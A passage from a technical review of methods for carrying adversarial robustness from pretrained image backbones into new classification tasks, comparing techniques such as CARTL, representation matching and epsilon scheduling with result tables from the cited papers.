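3. Lower the learning rate and train all the weights except the batch-normalisation parameters for another 10,000 iterations, using the stored features in the penalty.

Anyone repeating this will have to tune the learning rate, because the main text gives 0.001 and the appendix a fixed 0.01.

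Storing the features avoids running a second network at every step, but it rules out random crops and flips, since the stored features belong to the original image. Shafahi and colleagues considered reusing the stored features for altered copies, but found that the features of an image and its altered copy were about 5.5 apart on average. They judged this too far and dropped augmentation. Running the frozen backbone on each altered copy would allow augmentation but add one forward pass per step.

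The table shows the results of transferring a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from *CARTL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021), which repeated the experiment with a slightly deeper network. Both groups used PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, but Shafahi and colleagues ran 20 steps and Chen and colleagues ran 100.

| Penalty λ | Shafahi: clean | Shafahi: robust | Chen: clean | Chen: robust |
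|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 89.07% | 0.61% | – | – |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% | 89.87% | 0.22% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% | – | – |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% | 84.86% | 8.59% |
| 0.01 | 77.73% | 17.55% | 81.45% | 16.67% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% | 74.87% | 17.59% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% | – | – |

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.005, fine-tuning gains 7.3 points of clean accuracy over the frozen backbone and loses only 0.1 points of robust accuracy. Lowering λ to 0.001 gains another 6.8 points of clean accuracy but loses 12.9 points of robust accuracy. The comparison with the frozen backbone is not exact, because its final layer was trained on augmented images.

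Chen and colleagues reproduced the original trade-off, but at different values of λ. Their results follow almost the same curve, and their result at λ = 0.01 nearly matches the original at 0.0025. At λ = 0.005, they got only half as much robust accuracy as the original. The best λ therefore differs between setups, and choosing it requires attacking validation images, even though training needs no attacks.

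The gain was smaller when Shafahi and colleagues transferred between two halves of the CIFAR-100 classes. With λ = 0.01, fine-tuning reached 63.32% clean and 15.68% robust accuracy, compared with 58.48% and 15.86% for a frozen backbone. With λ = 0.005, robust accuracy fell to 10.52%.

### Why matching clean features can fail

A fine-tuned backbone could match every stored feature exactly and still be fragile. The triangle inequality limits how far a perturbation δ can shift the new features:

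$$\|z(x+\delta)-z(x)\|\;\le\;\|z(x+\delta)-z_0(x+\delta)\|+\|z_0(x+\delta)-z_0(x)\|+\|z_0(x)-z(x)\|$$

The penalty keeps the last term small. Adversarial pretraining keeps the middle one small, at least on images like those in the source dataset. Nothing limits the first term, the mismatch between the two backbones on attacked images.

Suppose each image is a single number, the two training images are 0 and 1, and the robust backbone computes z₀(x) = x. A new backbone with z(x) = x + 5 sin(2πx) matches the robust backbone's features on both images, so its penalty is zero. Moving the first image from 0 to 0.05 shifts the robust backbone's feature by 0.05 and the new backbone's by about 1.6, which is more than the distance between the two training images.

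Real fine-tuning is less likely to produce such a function, because it starts from the robust weights and has to match thousands of images. The method is therefore plausible, but it guarantees nothing about attacked images.

A clean-feature penalty can also be used to protect clean accuracy rather than robustness. *LORE* (2025) considers adding one to an adversarial loss for CLIP, whose original features are accurate but not robust. In its preliminary experiments, this simple combination gave a poor trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

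### Robust representation matching

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, use a similar penalty to train a new network from random weights. A robust teacher T supplies the features, and a student S of any architecture learns to reproduce them:

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}(S(x),y)+L_R\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big)\big]$$

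L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, g_S and g_T are the student's and teacher's features before the final layer, and L_R measures the difference between them. λ multiplies the classification loss, so a smaller value puts more weight on matching the teacher's features. λ can't be zero, because the student's final layer would get no gradient.

Only the teacher's training uses adversarial examples. After that, each training step runs one batch of unmodified images through both networks and updates only the student. If the two networks' feature vectors differ in length, an extra layer in one network makes the lengths match.

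The main test used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack was AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, with 50 steps, ten restarts and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | Robust | Minutes | Minutes including teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.50% | 48.38% | 1,808 | – |
| The same with a faster training recipe | 83.73% | 50.47% | 193 | – |
| Free adversarial training | 77.74% | 45.20% | 58 | – |
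| Matching a small VGG11 teacher | 76.17% | 49.30% | 30 | 58 |
| Matching a ResNet-18 teacher | 80.32% | 48.67% | 32 | 92 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues report an average speed-up of 58 times over PGD training. Most of the speed-up comes from lower-precision arithmetic and a different learning-rate schedule, which that PGD baseline lacks. Compared with PGD training that uses the same recipe, matching is about six times as fast with a ready-made teacher and two to three times as fast if the engineer also has to train the teacher.

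Another experiment used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Training a ResNet-50 to match an AlexNet teacher took 14 hours, or 47 including the teacher's training, instead of 254. Clean accuracy fell from 95.47% to 88.19% and robust accuracy from 84.36% to 67.90%. The AlexNet had 87.67% clean and 75.24% robust accuracy, so using it directly would have given better robustness than the ResNet-50 trained to match it.

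Copying a teacher's robustness into a smaller network using only clean images works badly. With a ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-10, a VGG11 student had 23.74% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1, compared with 46.08% for a VGG11 trained adversarially.

Other ways of copying a teacher did worse:

- **Matching outputs.** Students that copied a teacher's softened output probabilities seemed robust at first. When Vaishnavi and colleagues divided the scores by 30, the same factor as in training, a student with a ResNet-18 teacher fell to 2.83% robust accuracy. The apparent robustness had come from vanishing gradients.
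- **Rebuilding the dataset.** A ResNet-50 trained on the robust images that Ilyas and colleagues construct had 21.8% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.5, but only 2.3% at ℓ2 1.

All these students learned the same task as their teacher. A robust ImageNet backbone could supply target features for a new task in the same way, but Vaishnavi and colleagues did not test this.

### Matching gradients across tasks

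Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, transfer robustness to a new task by matching input gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each pixel. Unlike features computed on clean images, these gradients describe how a network responds when an image is perturbed, but only for very small perturbations.

They first train a new final layer on a robust teacher, using clean downstream images, and then freeze the whole teacher. The student minimises

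$$L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\|J_S-J_T\|_2^2$$

where J_S and J_T are the two networks' input gradients. L_adv comes from a third network that tries to tell the student's gradients from the teacher's, and the student learns to fool it. The word "adversarial" in the method's name refers to this contest, not to perturbed images.

The next table shows transfers to CIFAR-10 from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. The two students differ only in how Chan and colleagues enlarged the images for the teacher. All attacks use PGD with an ℓ∞ perturbation bound of 8/255.

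| Model | Clean | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen robust backbone | 77.2% | 33.9% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| Gradient matching, ordinary enlargement | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Gradient matching, learned enlargement | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 87.25% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The student with learned enlargement performs best under a five-step attack but worst under a 100-step attack. The student with ordinary enlargement comes within 2.3 points of adversarial training, a strong result if it holds up under other attacks. That is uncertain because a third student, whose images had randomly placed borders, had 35.8% accuracy under a single-step attack and 37.6% under a 100-step attack. The longer attack should reduce accuracy more, so gradient masking is possible.

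An epoch of gradient matching took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

### Limiting amplification with CARTL

Chen and colleagues address the possibility that retrained layers amplify small shifts in the features they receive. A layer's Lipschitz constant Λ is the most by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs. For a network of L layers,

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\;\le\;\Lambda_L\,\Lambda_{L-1}\cdots\Lambda_1\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

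CARTL, short for cooperative adversarially-robust transfer learning, works in two stages:

1. **Source pretraining.** The provider of the backbone decides how many final blocks, k, the user will retrain. The provider then runs adversarial training with seven-step PGD and adds a penalty on the distance between the features of each clean image and its perturbed version, measured where the frozen part will end.
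2. **Downstream training.** The user freezes the weights before that point and trains the last k blocks on unmodified images. After each update, the user rescales every trainable weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W):

$$W\;\leftarrow\;\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)},\qquad 0<\beta\le 1$$

Only the first stage uses adversarial examples. The second stage approximates σ(W) with one iteration per update, which takes little compute, but Chen and colleagues do not report training times.

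The experiments tested each stage by transferring a WideResNet-34-10 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 100-step PGD with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Method | Last 4 blocks | Last 6 blocks | Last 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard partial fine-tuning | 83.22% / 25.23% | 86.92% / 25.38% | 90.82% / 18.54% |
| With the weight constraint | 83.72% / 26.29% | 86.87% / 27.95% | 90.92% / 29.97% |
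| Full CARTL | 85.51% / 28.47% | 87.79% / 30.94% | 91.30% / 29.34% |

With eight blocks retrained, the weight constraint alone adds 11 points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. The special pretraining adds two or three points when the user retrains fewer blocks, but nothing with eight. An engineer can apply the constraint to any robust backbone, whereas full CARTL needs one pretrained for a particular k. The smallest β tested, 0.4, always gave the highest robust accuracy, so a smaller value might do better.

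Even standard partial fine-tuning of six blocks gives higher clean and robust accuracy here than learning without forgetting does with a penalty of λ = 0.01. Chen and colleagues froze the learned scales and shifts of every batch-normalisation layer in all the partial fine-tuning runs in this table, which may partly explain the difference.

In a separate test without CARTL, they also froze the running statistics in the frozen blocks. Together, these two changes raised robust accuracy from 3.88% to 11.52% when a CIFAR-10 network was transferred to house-number images, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. On German traffic signs, robust accuracy rose by 4.3 points and clean accuracy fell by 4.1.

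CARTL also had the highest robust accuracy in four other transfers between small-image datasets. Its largest improvement over partial fine-tuning was in the transfer from CIFAR-100 to traffic signs, where it reached 47.34% robust accuracy, compared with 30.25% for partial fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting came last each time, but Chen and colleagues fixed its λ at 0.1 instead of tuning it for each dataset.

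The constraint does not guarantee that the retrained blocks shrink a perturbation. Batch normalisation divides signals by their standard deviation, which can undo the rescaling. Chen and colleagues also compute σ(W) from filter weights reshaped into a matrix, and for a 3 × 3 filter the true amplification can be up to three times σ(W). The evidence for CARTL's robustness therefore comes from the attack results.

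### Recent work on Lipschitz constraints

Since 2025, researchers have continued to limit Lipschitz constants, but mostly in networks trained for a single task. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks with similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The constrained network loses accuracy more gradually as the ℓ2 attack budget grows. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) adds a Lipschitz penalty to a three-layer network and tests it with single-step, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. This network reaches only about 76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the results are weak evidence about large pretrained backbones.

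*LipSSD* (2026) builds the constraint into an object detector. Training takes about twice as long as for an ordinary detector, but the trained detector runs just as fast. The paper suggests that harder datasets may need ImageNet backbones pretrained under the same constraint, which it leaves to future work. Testing CARTL's second stage on such a backbone would be a natural next step.

### Averaging weights

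Weight averaging combines two trained networks of the same architecture into one:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}}=\beta\,\theta_1+(1-\beta)\,\theta_2$$

*Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the parameters of networks that resist attacks under different norms. Changing the averaging coefficient β trades robustness under one norm for robustness under another without further training. The original networks still need adversarial training.

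Averaging works only when the networks are closely related. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), mixing a standard and a robust vision transformer with separate training histories immediately lowered both clean and robust accuracy. When the two differed only in small added layers, changing β smoothly shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

Fine-tuning starts from the robust backbone's weights, so averaging the original and fine-tuned weights might recover some lost robustness. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes earlier work that mixes pretrained and fine-tuned weights, but the benefit it cites is accuracy on images that differ naturally, not robustness to attacks. An engineer could test the idea with very little computation by mixing the two backbones at several values of the mixing weight β, retraining the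 final layer for each, and attacking the resulting models.

### Leaving the backbone untouched

Visual prompting also keeps a robust model's weights fixed. To make up for its lower clean accuracy, Li and colleagues propose dividing the model's 1,000 outputs into random groups, keeping the highest score in each group, and assigning the new labels to groups. They report better clean accuracy with robustness preserved, but their comparison of source models used only a single-step attack.

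*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* places an auto-encoder, a network that rebuilds its input, in front of a standard model. The auto-encoder can be trained without access to that model.

### What each method requires

| Method | Where adversarial examples enter | What the engineer needs | Tested on a new task? | Strongest attack above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | Source pretraining | A robust backbone | Yes | 100-step PGD |
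| Robust representation matching | Teacher training | A robust teacher for the same task | No | 50-step AutoPGD, ten restarts |
| Gradient matching | Teacher training | A robust teacher of any architecture | Yes | 100-step PGD |
| Weight constraint alone | Source pretraining | A robust backbone | Yes | 100-step PGD |
| Full CARTL | Source pretraining | A backbone pretrained for the chosen k | Yes | 100-step PGD |
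| Visual prompting | Source pretraining | A robust model with its original final layer | Yes | Single gradient step |

None of these results comes from AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies could be several points lower, and the ranking could change. The transfers in the first five rows also use small images, not robust ImageNet backbones.

The savings also look smaller compared with newer forms of adversarial fine-tuning. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* argues that high robustness still requires attacks during fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the single-step attack it favours takes only about twice as much computation as standard fine-tuning. By the same arithmetic, a single-step epoch in Chan and colleagues' setup would take roughly 200 seconds, compared with 347 seconds for gradient matching.

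Higher clean accuracy may therefore be a better reason than speed to use these methods. On CIFAR-10, CARTL with eight retrained blocks has 91.30% clean and 29.34% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of a similar network gives 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy in experiments by Shafahi and colleagues. For an engineer who has downloaded a robust backbone and can accept lower robust accuracy in exchange for higher clean accuracy, the weight constraint with frozen batch-normalisation scales is the easiest option to try first.

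## Starting adversarial fine-tuning from a robust backbone

Training on attacked downstream images can start from random weights, a standard backbone or a robust one. Adversarial fine-tuning creates robustness by itself, so a robust backbone is worth using only if it produces a better final model or takes less compute than the other starting points. It is clearly better than random weights, and it helps most over a standard backbone when training is short, few weights change or the perturbation budget (ε) is large. After long and careful training, a good standard backbone can match it on some tasks.

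### Robust pretraining compared with random weights

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially pretrained a wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They then fine-tuned all its weights on adversarially perturbed CIFAR images for five epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001. They compare it with networks trained adversarially on CIFAR from random weights, which takes 100 epochs in their set-up. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and used ten steps in training and 20 in testing.

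| Start | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Robust backbone | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Starting from a robust backbone raises robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy barely changes, so the gain does not come from better ordinary classification. It also takes a twentieth as many epochs on the new task, assuming a pretrained robust backbone is already available.

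Overfitting probably explains much of the difference. Wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone learn to classify every attacked training image correctly, but only 45.8% of attacked test images. Pretraining adds more than a million images on which the network can learn to resist attacks. These images need not show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data of a smaller network, its robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points.

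Much of the robustness is already in the backbone. Freezing it and training only the final layer on attacked images gave robust accuracy of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the results of training from random weights.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. After rounding, the CIFAR-10 figures for random weights match those of a published network that Shafahi and colleagues also tested, so the baseline and the model started from robust weights may differ in architecture and training recipe. A stronger attack with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts lowered the robust start's accuracy to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images, still 7.1 points above the baseline, which was tested only against the weaker attack.

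The experiment also can't separate the benefit of pretraining on more images from the benefit of attacking those images during pretraining. That would need a comparison with a standard backbone fine-tuned in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that pretraining without attacks, or with attacks aimed at one chosen wrong class, gave no substantial robustness, and they publish no figures for it.

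### When labels are scarce

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have far more training images than many engineers can label. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues got better results from training a linear probe on clean images, using a robust ImageNet backbone, than from adversarial fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning became the more robust method only with more images per class.

In the same experiment, adversarial training from random weights gave lower clean and robust accuracy than fine-tuning the robust backbone, so robust pretraining also helps when labels are scarce.

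A probe has few weights to fit and cannot damage the features it receives, which probably explains why it does better than fine-tuning on small datasets. Shafahi and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning with three-step attacks takes about three times as much compute as the probe. The difference would be larger if the probe used stored features.

Their comparison leaves out the standard backbone, which is the start most engineers already have.

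### Standard weights under a fixed budget

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* compares standard and robust ImageNet weights as starting points for two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. It tests full fine-tuning, linear probing and four methods that train a small share of the weights: adapters, LoRA, bias-only tuning and visual prompt tuning, which adds learned inputs to each layer. All six methods train on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 images, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

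Starting from robust weights gave higher robust accuracy in every combination, and the gap was widest when most of the backbone stayed frozen. On Caltech-256 under ten-step PGD, none of the five partial methods reached 20% robust accuracy from standard weights, while the same methods on Swin-B reached between 50.25% and 54.47% from robust weights. Adversarial linear probes on standard weights stayed below 5% on both datasets.

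The poor results of the partial methods make sense because an adversarial loss can't change frozen layers. If those layers turn a tiny perturbation into a large shift in the features, a new final layer can do little except avoid the features that shift most. Full fine-tuning can correct the layers, and it was the best of the six methods for standard weights.

CLIP weights, which were pretrained on a much larger dataset but without adversarial training, were no more robust after fine-tuning than standard ImageNet weights. This result holds when the perturbation budget is 8/255 throughout training, but it changes considerably with a different schedule.

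### Why learning starts late

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* examines full fine-tuning from six standard backbones on five datasets: Aircraft, Caltech-256, Cars, CUB200 (birds) and Dogs. Each run lasts 50 epochs, and the attacks use self-adjusting PGD (APGD).

With a fixed training budget, some models barely learn the task. At ℓ∞ 4/255, the standard Swin-B reaches 7.70% clean and 4.80% robust accuracy on the 100 classes of Aircraft. At 8/255, a standard ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, reaches 1.60% and 1.50%, where guessing would give about 1%. The problem is less severe on easier tasks such as Caltech-256, where Swin-B reaches 79.97% clean and 57.16% robust accuracy at 4/255.

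The failures begin early in training. In standard fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255, it stays below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, about epoch 25 on Cars and past epoch 30 on Aircraft. Runs with longer delays end with lower accuracy, and the correlation exceeds 0.9.

That correlation alone does not prove that the delay causes the low accuracy, because a larger budget both increases the delay and makes the task harder. The loss curves provide further evidence. On Cars, fixed-budget training of Swin-B barely reduces the adversarial loss for 20 epochs, and the clean loss stays almost as high. This differs from the overfitting in the CIFAR experiments, since the network has not yet fitted even its training images.

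### Raising ε gradually

The paper's remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, lets the model learn the task before it has to resist attacks. At epoch t, training uses a budget of α(t) times the final budget:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

The default is T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 in a run of 50 epochs, which gives three phases:

1. Until epoch 12, train all the weights on unmodified images. Swin-B needed about 11 epochs of this on Aircraft to get close to its final accuracy.
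2. From epoch 12 to epoch 37, raise the budget in a straight line. For a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 25 is 13/25 of that, or about 2.1/255.
3. From epoch 37 on, train at the full budget.

An engineer whose code skips the attack when ε is zero also saves about a fifth of the computation with seven-step attacks.

Averaged over all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, the schedule raises clean accuracy from 38% to 76% and robust accuracy from 21% to 36% at 4/255. At 8/255, clean accuracy rises from 19% to 69% and robust accuracy from 8% to 22%. Clean accuracy improves in every case, but the fixed budget still gives higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 cases at 4/255 and three at 8/255.

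The ramp matters as much as the delay. The paper tests this with Swin-B on Cars at 4/255.

| Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget from the start | 60.20% | 31.90% |
| Jump to the full budget at epoch 12 | 1.90% | 1.40% |
| Ramp from epoch 0 to 50 | 82.30% | 40.30% |
| Ramp from epoch 5 to 25 | 81.10% | 48.60% |
| Ramp from epoch 12 to 37 (default) | 84.70% | 43.20% |

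Jumping straight to the full budget at epoch 12 destroys what the model has learned, and it does not recover. Compared with the default, a ramp that ends at epoch 25 raises robust accuracy by 5.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points, so T₂ is worth tuning.

A weakness of these baselines is their learning-rate search, which took 30 minutes per configuration and compared rates by clean accuracy. The search used the fixed-budget runs, which should have favoured them over the schedule, but a longer search might have prevented some of the failures. Repeated runs also vary. Swin-B's fixed-budget clean accuracy on Cars at 8/255 is 13.20% in the main results and 6.50% in a later comparison.

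### Expected robustness

The same paper proposes expected robustness, which averages accuracy over every attack budget from zero to the target ε_g:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\, d\varepsilon$$

In practice, one attacks the model at each whole step of 1/255 and joins the results with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, with Aᵢ as the accuracy at a budget of i/255, the estimate is

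$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{A_0}{2}+A_1+A_2+A_3+\frac{A_4}{2}\right)$$

Shafahi and colleagues report the average of clean and robust accuracy, which is the crudest version of this estimate because it uses only the two end points.

Expected robustness can rank models differently from robust accuracy at the target attack strength. For Swin-B on Dogs at 4/255, the fixed budget gives higher robust accuracy than the schedule (26.89% versus 24.32%). The schedule gives higher expected robustness (48.50% versus 44.17%) because the scheduled model is more accurate on clean images and under weak attacks.

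Ranking by expected robustness, the uniform average over perturbation strengths, suits a system that faces each strength equally often. A deliberate attacker has no reason to use less than the full perturbation budget, so a security team should choose by robust accuracy at that budget and treat expected robustness as extra information.

### How much of the gap the schedule closes

The paper also directly compares the two recipes on three of the datasets, starting from robust backbones. The next table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for ConvNeXt-B at 4/255.

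| Start and training budget | Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed | 7.60% / 4.50% | 83.27% / 61.54% | 69.60% / 43.20% |
| Standard, scheduled | 78.40% / 38.00% | 89.41% / 61.45% | 88.90% / 57.70% |
| Robust, fixed | 78.30% / 62.00% | 85.20% / 67.11% | 86.10% / 68.40% |
| Robust, scheduled | 80.20% / 49.70% | 87.92% / 66.89% | 88.40% / 63.90% |

When fine-tuned with the schedule, the standard backbone matches or beats the clean accuracy of the robust backbone fine-tuned with a fixed budget, but its robust accuracy is still 24 points lower on Aircraft, 11 on Cars and 6 on Caltech-256. The amount of pretraining data does not explain this gap, because the standard ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

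Across the four architectures with both kinds of backbone, the schedule closes between 21% and 58% of the gap in robust accuracy on Aircraft and Cars. On Caltech-256, where the fixed budget already works fairly well, the schedule closes almost none of the gap in the cases with complete figures.

When fine-tuning starts from a robust backbone, the schedule mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. On Aircraft, it lowers ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy by 12.3 points and raises its clean accuracy by 1.9 points. The fixed budget is therefore the better choice for a robust backbone when the goal is resistance to full-strength attacks.

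One standard backbone, a ConvNeXt-B from CLIP, achieves higher robust accuracy on Cars at 4/255 than any robust backbone. It reaches 90.90% clean and 74.10% robust accuracy with the schedule, compared with only 2.80% and 1.60% with the fixed budget, so part of its earlier failure came from the training schedule rather than the weights. However, it trails the robust ConvNeXt-B by 11 points on Aircraft and 14 on Caltech-256, so large-scale pretraining does not reliably replace adversarial pretraining.

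### Forty backbones, two losses

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained backbones, each fine-tuned on six datasets that have between 1,020 and 6,922 training images each. All training attacks use an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. It tests the models on clean images, adversarial attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and common corruptions such as blur.

The experiments use two losses. One is the ordinary adversarial loss. The other, TRADES, adds the loss on the unmodified image x to a penalty for giving a different prediction on the attacked image x′:

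$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, KL measures how much two such lists differ, and β is 1 throughout.

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet and fine-tuned with TRADES ranked first, averaging 66% accuracy over all the datasets and tests. The best robust backbone, also a ConvNeXt-B, ranked ninth with 55%. It was pretrained only on the smaller ImageNet, so the ranking doesn't separate the effect of robust pretraining from that of more data.

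Five architectures have both standard and robust versions pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows average accuracies calculated from the published total scores.

| Architecture | Ordinary adversarial loss: standard | Ordinary adversarial loss: robust | TRADES: standard | TRADES: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.0% | 45.9% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
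| ConvNeXt-T | 47.3% | 35.4% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B | 37.7% | 25.8% | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| DeiT-S | 28.0% | 37.2% | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26.3% | 39.3% | 29.6% | 32.8% |

The robustly pretrained backbone has the higher average score in five of the ten comparisons. DeiT-S and ResNet-50 benefit from robust pretraining with either loss, while ViT-B and ConvNeXt-T do better without it. The averages include results on clean and corrupted images, so a backbone can score well without being the most robust at ℓ∞ 4/255.

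This looks much less favourable to robust backbones than the scheduling experiments do. The score was different, and the tuning was also more thorough. It lasted 140 minutes per configuration, allowed separate learning rates for the backbone and the final layer, and judged them by the adversarial loss. Better tuning may prevent some of the failures that a fixed budget causes. Neither study tested the schedule under these conditions.

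The attack figures may also be too high. Each test image seems to face only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, not all of them.

When fine-tuning lasts five epochs instead of 50, robust backbones take the first four places in a Borda count, which ranks the models on each dataset and test and adds up the points. They do less well on average accuracy, where the robust version leads in only four of the ten matched pairs and no model exceeds 26%. Batches held 1,042 images, so five epochs amounted to only five to 35 weight updates.

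The choice of loss had a clearer effect. The ten best results after 50 epochs all used TRADES, which raised the winning backbone's average from 53% to 66%. TRADES helped convolutional networks and networks that combine convolution with attention, but made little difference on average to pure transformers. It needs more memory because it keeps results for both the clean and the attacked image.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends fine-tuning a robust backbone with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. The evidence for this is thin. All five robust backbones had ordinary adversarial pretraining, so switching losses always meant using TRADES, which did better anyway. On five of six datasets, the best model that started from a robust backbone had switched losses. A result at least that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time, not 4% as the paper reports.

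Adversarial linear probing with TRADES was the best low-compute predictor of the 50-epoch ranking. It is useful for narrowing a list of backbones that are all standard or all robust, but not for choosing between the two kinds, because freezing the layers gives robust backbones a large advantage.

### Choosing the start

The first row that fits the project gives a reasonable default.

| Situation | Start | Training |
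|---|---|---|
| Very few labelled images per class | Robust backbone | Train a linear probe on clean images, and keep adversarial fine-tuning only if it improves robust accuracy on validation images |
| Compute for only a few epochs, or most weights must stay frozen | Robust backbone | Adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed ε |
| Required ℓ∞ budget near 8/255 | Robust backbone | Adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed ε |
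| Required ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or less, with compute for about 50 epochs | Try a robust backbone and a standard one pretrained on more data | Full fine-tuning, with a fixed ε for the robust backbone and a schedule for the standard one |

If no robust version of the required architecture exists, the best substitute is to fine-tune all the weights of a standard backbone while gradually increasing ε. Adapters and other partial methods are poor choices in this case. Starting from random weights makes sense only when no pretrained network suits the input, for example because the images have extra colour channels.

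No study has reliably established how many images adversarial fine-tuning needs to outperform the probe, and the boundary between 4/255 and 8/255 is only a rough guide. On difficult tasks such as Aircraft, the robust start works better even at 4/255. Where it is practical to try two starts, the choice should be based on robust accuracy at the required perturbation budget, measured with AutoAttack on the same validation images.

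## Methods that improve adversarial fine-tuning of robust backbones

Adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights can make a robust backbone worse. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua et al.) reports an example in which a robust Swin-B was adapted to Stanford Dogs. Training every weight on attacked images gave 65.85% clean accuracy and 24.79% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. Training only the final layer on attacked images gave 91.55% clean and 45.45% robust accuracy. Full fine-tuning could have matched this by leaving the backbone unchanged, so its updates must have overwritten features that the task needed.

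Dogs is an extreme case because its photographs come from ImageNet. Pretraining had already covered the breeds, and perhaps some of the test images.

Small datasets also lead to overfitting. When Liu and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 31.38% and then fell to 28.52% by the end of training. On their other four datasets, robust accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

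Liu and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the model close to its pretraining: penalising changes to the features of attacked images, and training on ImageNet images alongside the new ones. Neither improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. RoLI instead changes the starting point, TWINS changes the normalisation, and AutoLoRa changes the path of the gradients. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* points out that all three assume a robust backbone.

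### Inherited and newly learned robustness

RoLI grew out of an experiment on where a fine-tuned model's robustness comes from. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the same robust backbone twice, once on unmodified images (standard fine-tuning) and once on attacked ones (adversarial fine-tuning). Training on unmodified images adds no robustness, so the researchers attribute any that remains after standard fine-tuning to pretraining and the rest to adversarial fine-tuning. The table shows robust accuracy for Swin-B under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

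| Weights trained | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: adversarial | Caltech-256: standard | Caltech-256: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
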